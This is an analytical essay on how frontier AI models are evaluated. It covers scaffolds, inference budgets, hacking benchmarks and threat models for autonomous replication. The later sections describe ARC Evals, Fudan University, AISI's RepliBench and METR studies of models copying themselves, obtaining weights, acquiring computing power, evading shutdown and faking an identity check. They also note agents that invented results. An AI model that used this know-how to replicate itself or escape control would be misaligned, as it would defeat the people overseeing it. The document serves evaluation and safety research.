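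A new flagship model scored 9 points below its predecessor in the same scaffold, which was a warning sign. To act on it, someone had to distrust the low score and try another scaffold, in this case a product that anyone could buy. Experience with earlier models may even have been a handicap, if CORE-Agent's instructions were based on it.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested for such differences under controlled conditions. GAIA's questions require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. The study ran five models three times on each of 139 questions, using three scaffolds: ReAct; one that splits the work between a planner, an actor and a rater; and one that writes a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 got 56 per cent right with ReAct and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by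 only 4 percentage points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

The 28-point gap for Opus probably overstates how much a scaffold's structure can change the score. ReAct had a web browser instead of the web search tool the other two scaffolds had, and it lacked their text editor. Those two shared the same tools, and the study's statistical model gave them nearly equal advantages over ReAct for Opus, so the tools could account for much of the difference. The gap also excludes runs that crashed because of an error in Anthropic's service, and counting those as wrong answers halves it to 14 points. All the models also ran with their reasoning mode off, partly to control costs, whereas a tester trying to measure a model's full ability would turn it on.

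Still, the ReAct scaffold was the unmodified default in the collection of tests that accompanies AISI's Inspect software, so an evaluator who accepted the default would have got the 56 per cent. The study recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, which costs money but takes no special insight.

There are hardly any general rules for choosing which alternative scaffold to try. The scaffold that plans everything first helped Opus on hard questions, but with it Haiku, the smallest model in the GAIA study, scored under 23 per cent on the easy ones. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that the best scaffold for Claude and GPT models changed from one benchmark to the next, and that OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, never gave GPT its highest score. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), changing the scaffold could reverse the models' ranking on the same benchmark. If even the companies' own products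 aren't reliably the best for their models, a recruit from one of those companies would have had to experiment like everybody else.

The widest gap, 54 points, seems to have come from the adapter that connects a scaffold to the benchmark, and writing one is ordinary software engineering. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold, or harness, scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with the full one.

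Small studies can make scaffolds look more important than they are. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score by 27 points. But each task was worth nearly 7 points, so the difference was only four tasks, and the noise from a single trial was about 13 points. In October 2026, *What Does a Harness Buy?* noted that researchers still hadn't measured whether switching scaffolds changes a score more than rerunning the same one. Its tests found real effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold, but no scaffold was consistently better than the others.

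### Can a bigger budget replace skill?

A government that lacks skilled testers may still be able to pay for the model to work longer, try again after a wrong answer, and start over several times. If that brought out most of what a model could do, a shortage of expert scaffold builders would matter less.

AISI researchers and academic colleagues tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They used three simple techniques for every model and benchmark: a much larger token budget, automatic summaries of earlier work when the model's context filled up, and permission to submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs the model learned whether each answer was right. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, raising the budget beyond its usual level had these average effects:

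| Benchmark | Usual budget, up to | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

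The two large gains exceed the 8 points that METR's scaffolding had added to GPT-4, and they required no tuning to the benchmark. But they varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 questions, so each question counted for about 8 points. Scores on the software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already gave models large budgets on them. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

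Repeated answers raised scores in every case, by 6 to 17 points over the model's first submission, but the study gave credit if any submission was right. An attacker who can run code and see whether it works has much the same advantage, while someone asking for expert advice often can't tell which one of twelve answers is correct.

Repeated attempts may also make the choice of scaffold matter less. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three scaffolds for each of three models on long AI research tasks. When only the best of three attempts counted, each model's scores differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, on a scale where 1 appears to be full marks, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The scaffolds differed more in how consistent their results were across attempts.

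But money can only partly replace skill. A larger budget won't fix an adapter that loses the model's answers. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes a public leaderboard on which one scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens as another with the same model and scored nearly 6 points lower. A larger budget would not have helped much in 2023 either. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, so a government that paid for ten times as many would probably have got the same score.

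Newer models make better use of a long run, so a tight token budget limits them more. They also gain less from splitting the budget across several separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did slightly worse with the budget divided among ten attempts than with all of it used on one. The evaluator's job here is mainly to plot the score against the tokens used and check whether it is still rising at the end.

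### Has the gap shrunk?

Elicitation probably makes less difference to newer models' results on software tasks than it did to older models'. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high elicitation. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores for later models. GPT-4o, from the same generation as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent.

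The gain narrowed partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve. The better scaffold removed about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's failures and 16 per cent of the two Opus models' failures, a much smaller difference than the one between gains of 15.6 and 4.4 percentage points. But the Opus range mixes two versions of the model, so some of the 4.4 points may come from the difference between versions rather than scaffolds.

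It has also become clearer that a scaffold can be simple. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest has about 100 lines, and its reported results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though each system's developers measured their own scores, on different models and dates. None of the eleven is built on LangChain or a similar general toolkit. The paper also describes a system by Lin and colleagues that improves scaffolds automatically. It started with only a command line and reached 71.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and the resulting scaffold also worked with other model families.

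One explanation is the labs' own training. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, now draws out much of the ability that testers once had to coax out, at least on the kinds of task that labs train for. The same person thought that models might still be under-elicited on messier work, where success is hard to check, and that enough effort might get them to give much more help with biological weapons. The post's author replied that evaluators consistently underestimate unused ability, because they would have to be better at elicitation than engineers who will have had years more to study the same models. This was mostly argument from experience, but it fits the measurements, since the null results come from software and similar tasks, and the clearest large gains in the inference study come from mathematics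 and expert questions.

The gap has not closed for every new model either. On the harder questions in the GAIA study, the most capable Anthropic model depended on the scaffold at least as much as the smaller ones did, contrary to the study's prediction that more capable models would depend on it less. CORE-Bench went wrong because a scaffold that suited the old model no longer suited a more capable new one, and that can happen again with any release. METR allows for this by choosing a scaffold afresh for each new model, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

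Condition (a) therefore holds much better for choosing a sound set-up and noticing when it has failed than for building a cleverer one. Choosing and checking the set-up could move a score by tens of points, enough to put a model on the wrong side of many thresholds, and it mattered in 2023, when popular agents did worse than a plain loop. Building something cleverer than a sound set-up added perhaps 8 points to GPT-4 and nothing measurable to Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. If governments needed rare people for elicitation, they needed them mostly to recognise a bad test, and there is little evidence that this takes unusual talent. Where testers found the fault, they did so by reading transcripts, trying a second scaffold or spending more on the run.

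## How well did people from other fields do the same work?

If people from other fields could get as much out of a model as specialists did, elicitation was not a rare skill. The best evidence comes from hacking tests in which teams with different backgrounds tried the same public tasks and a program checked the answers.

### Who invented the basic techniques

Evaluators took two of their most basic elicitation techniques from machine learning research published in 2022, before governments were testing frontier models.

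Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google Research published the earlier paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in January 2022. Prompts at the time often contained a few questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues added the working to each example, and the model then wrote out its own working before it answered. Eight such examples were enough for Google's PaLM model to set a record on a standard set of maths word problems.

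Three of the researchers separately wrote the working for the same examples, and every version beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin, so the technique did not depend on one gifted prompt writer. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Few organisations could train a model that large in 2022, but OpenAI was already selling access to one, GPT-3.

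Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), from Princeton and Google Research, followed in October with *ReAct*. Yao did the work as a Google intern. The method has the model write down a thought before it acts. To prepare the prompt, somebody does a few tasks by hand and types out what they were thinking along the way. The paper calls ReAct "intuitive and easy to design". It beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in a text game about household tasks and by 10 in a simulated online shop.

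They may have been wrong about why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that the gains in the household game came from examples that closely resembled the task, and that even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the results. People could evidently use ReAct successfully without understanding it, so its early users may have known little that a newcomer could not learn from the ReAct paper.

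Government testers later relied on both techniques. When the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, they ran the models in "a simple ReAct-style loop" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). (US AISI has since become CAISI.) They noted that the developers had already trained all the models in the test to reason before proposing an action, so testers got chain-of-thought reasoning along with the model. Testers could still make mistakes when using a published technique, though. The LangChain agent that did worse than METR's basic scaffold was also an implementation of ReAct.

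### Security researchers and Meta's test

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some of the tests measure whether a model can exploit memory bugs, programming errors that let a badly formed input corrupt a program's memory. Meta's researchers found that no model did very well and concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. People who argue that testing skills were scarce warn about this kind of reassuring low score.

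Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown security flaws in software, thought the test itself was at fault. According to two of its members, Glazunov and Brand (2024), the model received the whole source code of a small program and had to reply with a single input that would break it. It could not try anything out or write any reasoning. Human security researchers work by guessing, testing the guess and looking at what the program does, so Glazunov and Brand considered the tasks unrealistically hard.

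Their own system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length and gave it the tools a person would use, including a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. It checked solutions automatically and let the model restart several times. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, out of 1.00. For the memory corruption tests, the scores in both rows reflect a better crash detector that Project Zero had added.

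| Tests | Set-up | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | Meta's prompt | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Advanced memory corruption | Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 |

Project Zero reported up to a twentyfold improvement, from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00. That compares one attempt with the best of several, but on the buffer overflow tests the gap is still very large when both set-ups get the same number of attempts. Glazunov and Brand expected the score of Meta's set-up to level off at around 0.50 even with more attempts, because all its successes in Project Zero's runs were partial solutions worth half marks.

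Naptime's tools made less difference on the memory corruption tests. With Meta's original crash detection, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 on one attempt. The better detector alone doubled that to 0.32, and Naptime raised it only to 0.36. Glazunov and Brand then read through the results and found that some of the programs had an unintended flaw that was much easier to trigger than the intended one. When they removed it and reran the tests, their headline result, Naptime's best-of-20 score, fell from 0.76 to 0.55. They had found faults that made the models look too weak and another that made them look too strong.

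One of their fixes needed no security expertise. In its prompt for the buffer overflow tests, Meta hadn't told the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability. Adding a sentence to explain this raised the best-of-20 score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, from 0.26 to 0.72.

Meta develops frontier models itself, so working at an AI company did not guarantee a sound test. But Project Zero's researchers were not complete outsiders. They worked for Google, had been building Naptime since mid-2023, and planned to continue the project with colleagues at Google DeepMind. They said they drew mostly on their experience of finding vulnerabilities by hand and a couple of years of thinking about how to adapt that work to language models. They also got their best results with a competitor's model that was on sale to the public.

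Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, worked outside the benchmark too. Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, describes how it found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for the developers to fix it before release.

The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained less from Naptime than GPT-4 Turbo did. Its best-of-20 score rose from 0.38 to 0.56 on the memory corruption tests, but only from 0.19 to 0.21 on the buffer overflow tests. Glazunov and Brand thought smaller models struggled to use several tools in a row without a mistake. Security researchers who had tried the same approach before GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would probably have achieved less.

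### One benchmark, four teams

Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the contestant has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text, the flag. InterCode-CTF, which two of ReAct's inventors helped to create, was released in 2023 and consists of 100 such tasks from a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original tests but, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), struggled with those that required several steps of investigation.

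Three other teams then tried the benchmark, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists their results. In March 2024 Google DeepMind's dangerous-capability team reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 tasks, or just under 30 per cent. EnIGMA, an academic agent with specially designed interactive tools, solved 72 of 100 that September. In December Turtayev and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit Palisade Research, solved 81 of 85, or 95 per cent.

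The safety researchers at a leading lab had the lowest score, but the four teams did not take the same test. Palisade dropped 15 tasks, most of them because they needed internet resources that no longer existed. If EnIGMA's 72 successes were all among the remaining 85 tasks, its score on Palisade's version would be 85 per cent, and the gap between EnIGMA and Palisade would shrink from 23 points to about 10.

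The teams also used different models. Nobody has published a run of Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's scaffold, so how much of DeepMind's low score was due to the model is unknown. Palisade did run GPT-4o in several set-ups, which shows how much the scaffold could matter for a single model:

| Set-up for GPT-4o | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original InterCode scaffold | 1 | 26 |
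| Original InterCode scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| Palisade's ReAct scaffold, no planning step | 5 | 78 |
| The same, with GPT-4o also writing a plan | 5 | 79 |
| The same, with OpenAI's o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o solved 35 more tasks in Palisade's scaffold than in the original one, with half as many attempts. Using the stronger o1-preview model for planning added only two more. Most of the difference for GPT-4o therefore came from the scaffold. In the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks, or 31 per cent, which is close to DeepMind's result with Gemini. A weak set-up could in principle explain a score that low, though DeepMind used its own scaffold.

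Palisade made modest changes. Its staff read the logs and saw that agents often found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, so they allowed more turns. They raised the original scaffold's cutoff for each output from 500 characters to 3,500, and installed the software packages that the model kept trying to use. A more elaborate design that explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better. Scores rose steadily over several weeks.

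The 95 per cent score probably somewhat overstates the agent's general hacking ability. Palisade describes no held-out tasks, so it seems to have improved its agent on the same tasks that it reported. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, since the agent sometimes submitted an unrelated task's flag when stuck. To test for memorisation, Palisade told the agent to guess flags without doing the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which Palisade attributed to the tasks being easy. Dropping all nine would leave the score at about 95 per cent, but the test can't rule out subtler help from memorised solutions. Palisade thought memorisation might partly explain why GPT models started from a higher level than Gemini.

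Palisade also isn't clearly an outsider. It studies AI's hacking abilities because of the risks they pose, which puts it in or near the safety community, so the comparison doesn't show outsiders beating insiders. Two safety-minded teams got very different results on the same benchmark, and an academic group with no evident connection to either came much closer to the better result. Evidently, a team could score well without a safety background, and having one didn't guarantee a high score.

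### A university benchmark that a government adopted

The 27 people who built *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) were all at Stanford University. Many of them adapted and checked the tasks, and the team also included senior academics such as the cryptographer Dan Boneh and the machine learning researcher Percy Liang. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much of the safety community, paid for the work.

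Cybench contains 40 tasks from four professional-level CTF competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford took 17 from Hack The Box, 12 from SekaiCTF, nine from Glacier and two from HKCert, a government competition in Hong Kong. Each task has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team took during the competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Zhang's team wrote a working solution for every task to prove it was solvable, and broke tasks into smaller questions so that a model could get partial credit.

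US AISI adopted Cybench within months. It used the benchmark to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then in December 2024, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1. UK AISI did not use Cybench in either test. For o1, it used its own set of 47 tasks. Offensive security experts inside and outside the institute had privately written 32 of them, and the other 15 came from a competition run by students at New York University.

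US AISI used Stanford's tasks, but it fixed bugs in some of them and replaced Stanford's scaffold with new agents built with Inspect. The same models scored higher in its tests. On a single attempt, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5 per cent of the tasks in Stanford's tests and 25 per cent in US AISI's. o1-preview solved 10 per cent in Stanford's and 26 per cent in US AISI's.

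Stanford allowed the agent 15 steps and showed it only its original instructions and the last three steps. US AISI allowed 100 messages and kept the whole history in view. Zhang and colleagues tried four scaffolds with their two best models but kept the 15-step limit in all four, so they couldn't have found out whether a longer run would help.

The change also let models solve harder tasks. In the Stanford paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that, without hints, no model could solve a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. In US AISI's test, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a 20-minute task in seven of ten attempts and a 75-minute task in one of ten. An official who relied on the Stanford paper would have greatly underestimated how hard a task the models could solve.

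The Stanford team was good at building tasks but less good at drawing out the models' full abilities, at least in its first attempt. That fits the scarcity claim better than the other hacking results do. But the faults were a short run and a short memory, which US AISI overcame with a simple loop, more room and bug fixes. US AISI's published report doesn't give its testers' backgrounds, so we can't tell from it whether they came from the safety community.

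For the o1 test, US AISI also had help from hacking specialists who already worked for the US government, at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. These specialists joined US AISI's own experts in reading the transcripts. They judged how realistic the tasks were and what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks.

AI companies also adopted the benchmark. Anthropic had tracked Cybench for more than a year when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its Mythos model was later the first to complete every task, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

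By then outsiders were also entering agents in live hacking contests. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* reports on a contest in which AI teams kept pace with elite human teams and together solved all but one task. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes an agent that came first of 22 teams at a university event, 10 points ahead of the best human team. The winners of another contest released their agent for anyone to use, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). The agent ran several models at once, and another model passed useful discoveries between them. These teams had much better models than anyone had in 2023, so their success is better evidence of how far the skill had spread since then than of how common it was at the start.

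### Weak testing in applied fields

Evidence from a much larger group of researchers gives less support to the view that outsiders could do the work. *Frontier Lag* is an audit of academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compares the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. It measures the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was also growing by about 4 points a year.

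Few of the papers reported their settings fully. Only 21.2 per cent of the full texts on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was turned on. Yet more than half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

The 10.45 figure is uncertain because only 18.4 per cent of the full texts gave the date of the test, and the audit had to estimate many of the other dates. For the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller because these papers were more careful, but the estimated dates may also account for part of the 10.45 figure.

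The audit suggests cost, limited access and slow publication as possible reasons why researchers tested older models, but it did not test any of these explanations. Another possible reason is that a doctor who tests the free version of ChatGPT may want to know how well it answers the patients who use it. The audit also did not repeat any of the experiments with a better model or set-up.

Most of these researchers work in applied fields, not in machine learning, so their papers are weak evidence of what a competent machine learning engineer could have done. Their use of old models is also of little relevance, since a company would have given a government tester its newest one. The missing settings are more relevant, because a tester who doesn't know that reasoning can be turned on will probably get a low score. But some of the researchers may have chosen their settings well and left them out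 of the paper. At most, the audit is evidence that publishing tests of language models was far more common than testing them thoroughly. A government could not have assumed that anyone who had published such a paper was ready for the job.

### Who outside the safety community had the skill?

Condition (b), that few people outside the safety community had the skill, probably doesn't hold for hacking tests. Google's security researchers found the faults in Meta's test, and academics at Princeton helped to invent the loop that government testers later used. Most of these people worked at a large technology company or a leading university and had access to good models, so the skill may have been rare overall but not confined to people who worked on AI safety.

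The outsiders look better than they would have in 2023, for several reasons. Most of their results date from 2024, when the models were better and there was more published work to copy. Project Zero only began building Naptime in mid-2023, around the time governments were starting to recruit. Project Zero and Palisade also started from somebody else's low score, so they knew there might be something to fix, whereas a government testing an unreleased model has no such score to start from. And a team that tried and failed to improve on a published score would have had little reason to write a paper about it.

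Subject expertise seems to have mattered more than a safety background for designing a hacking test. Project Zero knew that the model needed a debugger and a chance to try things out because its own researchers needed them. Once a test was running, general engineering skill mattered more. To give the model more turns and longer outputs, as Palisade did, or longer runs, as US AISI did, someone had to notice that it was hitting the test's limits, which takes no special knowledge of hacking or AI risk. These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, all from hacking, where a flag or a crash shows whether the model succeeded. A tester who wants to know whether a model could escape human control has no such sign, and first has to work out what the model would need to be able to do.

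## Was threat modelling for autonomous AI a rarer skill?

An evaluator testing whether a model could escape human control first needs a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. People outside the AI safety community might have been able to run such a test but not design it. If so, governments may have needed that community for threat modelling, even if they could have found elicitation skills elsewhere.

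### From a harm to a test

Turning a threat model into a test takes five decisions:

1. Name the harm.
2. List the steps that would lead to it.
3. Find the abilities that each step needs.
4. Build tasks that call on those abilities.
5. Decide what score would matter, and what should follow from it.

ARC Evals, the group that became METR, was the first to work through these decisions for autonomous replication, a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself to other machines and keep running without human help. The harm is a growing population of copies that nobody controls. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) explain that this would make it harder to put an upper limit on other risks, because an evaluator would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. Even crude crimes such as blackmail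 could do serious damage on that scale.

Their list has four abilities: making money, using it to get more computing power, installing the system's own scaffold and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on new machines, and changing approach when something fails.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out of the list what might seem the hardest step, getting the weights past the developer's security. Somebody might steal or leak the weights, and then the model would not need to break out. If the test had required a break-out, more models would have failed it, and that result would have been falsely reassuring if the weights were stolen.

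They also chose tasks that were easier than the threat itself. A model that could replicate in messy real conditions should be able to do most or all of them, so a model that fails them is probably a long way from replicating. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model could replicate in those conditions.

The paper sets no pass mark. An early page by METR suggests that if a model crossed the threshold, companies might have to protect it better against theft and monitor it closely enough to notice unintended actions quickly.

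### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. It also had the Alignment Research Center, ARC Evals' parent, test the model for autonomous replication. OpenAI called the risk speculative and reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously.

The researchers first asked the model for plans to acquire money or copy itself to new servers. They then took it through the steps, running its commands and giving it the results. When it failed, they sometimes corrected a mistake to see how much further it would get. In an update on 17 March 2023, Beth Barnes of ARC Evals wrote that models had succeeded at several of the necessary components, but that the testing so far was "insufficient for many reasons".

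Kinniment and colleagues gave a fuller account later that year. They built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent 12 tasks, for 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. The hardest included carrying out a phishing attack on a volunteer and retraining a small model to handle longer texts. A person watched each run, intercepted anything that could affect outsiders, overrode the model's refusals and judged whether it had completed the task.

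The agents completed nine of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing news headlines and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. On harder tasks they repeated failed commands, invented results or misread error messages. In one phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the volunteer and built an unconvincing login page.

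Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication, but that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. Better scaffolds or fine-tuning might also change that conclusion. The released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the version ARC Evals had received before release, so the early test had understated the public model's abilities. A more skilled tester could not have solved this problem, because it was one of access.

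Kinniment and colleagues built their agents with moderate effort from publicly known techniques and did not present the design as a major technical contribution. The new parts of their work were the choice of question and the tasks that followed from it.

### Who else was asking in 2023?

Academic groups were already testing agents. Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals thought their work most resembled Mind2Web and WebArena, two 2023 projects that test whether agents can do simple jobs on websites. The main difference was that ARC Evals wanted to know how far models were from being able to cause a catastrophe.

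A small group of people shared that purpose. Jack Clark of Anthropic, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center helped write *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which argued that developers must test for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for a model's tendency to use them harmfully. Christiano also co-wrote the ARC Evals paper. So people at several labs and at least one university were thinking about the general problem by May 2023, but ARC Evals had already run a test.

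The idea soon spread beyond that circle. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* recounts that the developer of AutoGPT, the popular open-source agent, said a description of the GPT-4 tests had inspired him. ARC Evals took seriously the objection that such publications could help people build dangerous agents, and it initially withheld its agents' code. Some of the know-how was therefore scarce because the people who had it were cautious about sharing it.

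### Fudan University's copying experiment

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University's School of Computer Science in Shanghai reached a far more alarming conclusion in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers have no evident tie to ARC Evals.

The researchers gave each model a scaffold with command-line access and a prompt that made it plan three steps ahead. They told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device, then left it alone. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In one failed trial, an agent identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down its own model.

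Pan and colleagues used open models because a copy has to include the weights. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 could copy its scaffold, but both the original and the copy would stop working if OpenAI switched off its server.

Critics disputed what the successes meant. In the forum thread *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), named after the paper, Joseph Miller called this kind of replication just another programming task, and not an especially hard one. Will Howard pointed out that ordinary computer viruses already copy themselves. The models also worked under very favourable conditions. The agent started in a folder that contained its own code and weights, on a machine powerful enough to run a second copy, and nobody was trying to stop the copying. Of the four abilities on ARC Evals' list, the experiment tested installation and some recovery from errors,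 but not earning money or acquiring computing power.

The Fudan group answered some of this in a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The agent had to log in to a service to obtain a second machine, move its files there and find out which software was missing. Eleven of 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, including some with only about 14 billion parameters. The group rejected the criticism that this was mere copying and pasting, because the copy must run as a service, work independently of the original and have all its abilities, including the ability to replicate again. Those requirements do distinguish it from copying a file, but the researchers still supplied the login details and a suitable machine, so the experiment covers only the middle stage of the threat.

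Pan and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had elicited too little from their models, since stronger models had done worse on the companies' replication tests. But those tests had asked models to install a different, smaller model, and included obstacles that Fudan's did not, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet. The companies had not published enough about their scaffolds for outsiders to tell whether the suspicion was right.

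An outside group with ordinary engineering skills could therefore build a working replication test. The weak point was the inference from the test's result to the danger. The companies were partly responsible, because they had described the danger loosely. OpenAI's framework, as Pan and colleagues quote it, listed "self-replication with minimal human instruction" as a critical risk, and a reader could fairly conclude that the Fudan result met that description.

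### RepliBench takes the threat apart

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, is more systematic. It adapts fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts with a failure, such as a plane losing power, and asks what would have to go wrong to cause it, then what would cause each of those faults, until every branch ends in something checkable. The institute started with a model replicating across the internet and ended with 20 groups of tasks. The number of individual tasks is given as 65 in the announcement's text and 86 in a caption.

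The tree has four main branches: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running beyond human reach. Comparing the tree with the earlier tests shows how much each group had assumed.

| Part of the threat | ARC Evals, 2023 | Fudan, December 2024 | AISI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Left out, in case of theft | Supplied | Tested against defences of varying strength |
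| Obtaining money or computing power | A few tasks | Supplied | Tested, including identity checks |
| Installing a copy | Tested with a different, open model | Tested with the agent's own model | Tested, including copies that copy themselves |
| Staying in operation | One task | Demonstrated, with no success rate | Tested |

AISI tested seven frontier models. The best had a more than 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when it attempted only the hardest versions. The models were good at renting computing power but failed completely at a simulated identity check, which required a fabricated photo and a matching identity card. They also struggled to get past realistic defences around the weights and to set up copies that would last.

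The choice of measure depends on the threat model too. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of 15 has roughly an even chance of at least one success in ten. That chance is the right measure if failed attempts have no consequences, but it makes the model look much more dangerous than it is if the first failure alerts a fraud team and gets the account closed. The steps also have to work in sequence, and a model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

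AISI inferred that a model unable to do all the tasks probably couldn't replicate in the real world, but it did not claim that a model which passed every task could. The inference holds only if the tree includes every realistic route to replication. A missing branch would produce no error message or odd score, so somebody has to think of it rather than find it by reading transcripts.

Models have improved quickly on these tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, because they remained weak at the later stages and would have to go undetected throughout.

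### METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

By late 2025 METR was using threat models differently. In its November report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it considered two. One is "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to operate independently and evade shutdown, though the report describes no test of replication itself. The other is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or otherwise sets off a rapid jump in AI ability.

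METR measured the model's general ability on software tasks and used that to assess the threats. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR then projected the growth of OpenAI's time horizons six months ahead. In a pessimistic case, and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI might already have had similar models internally for 60 days, the time horizon would reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR adopted 20 hours as a cautious upper limit.

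Finally, METR asked whether a model with a 20-hour horizon could carry out either threat. Such a model would still fail half the time on jobs like setting up a language model service that survives hardware failures. METR thought hiding from police and fraud investigators would require much greater reliability on more complex operations. It added that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It therefore judged rogue replication very unlikely within six months.

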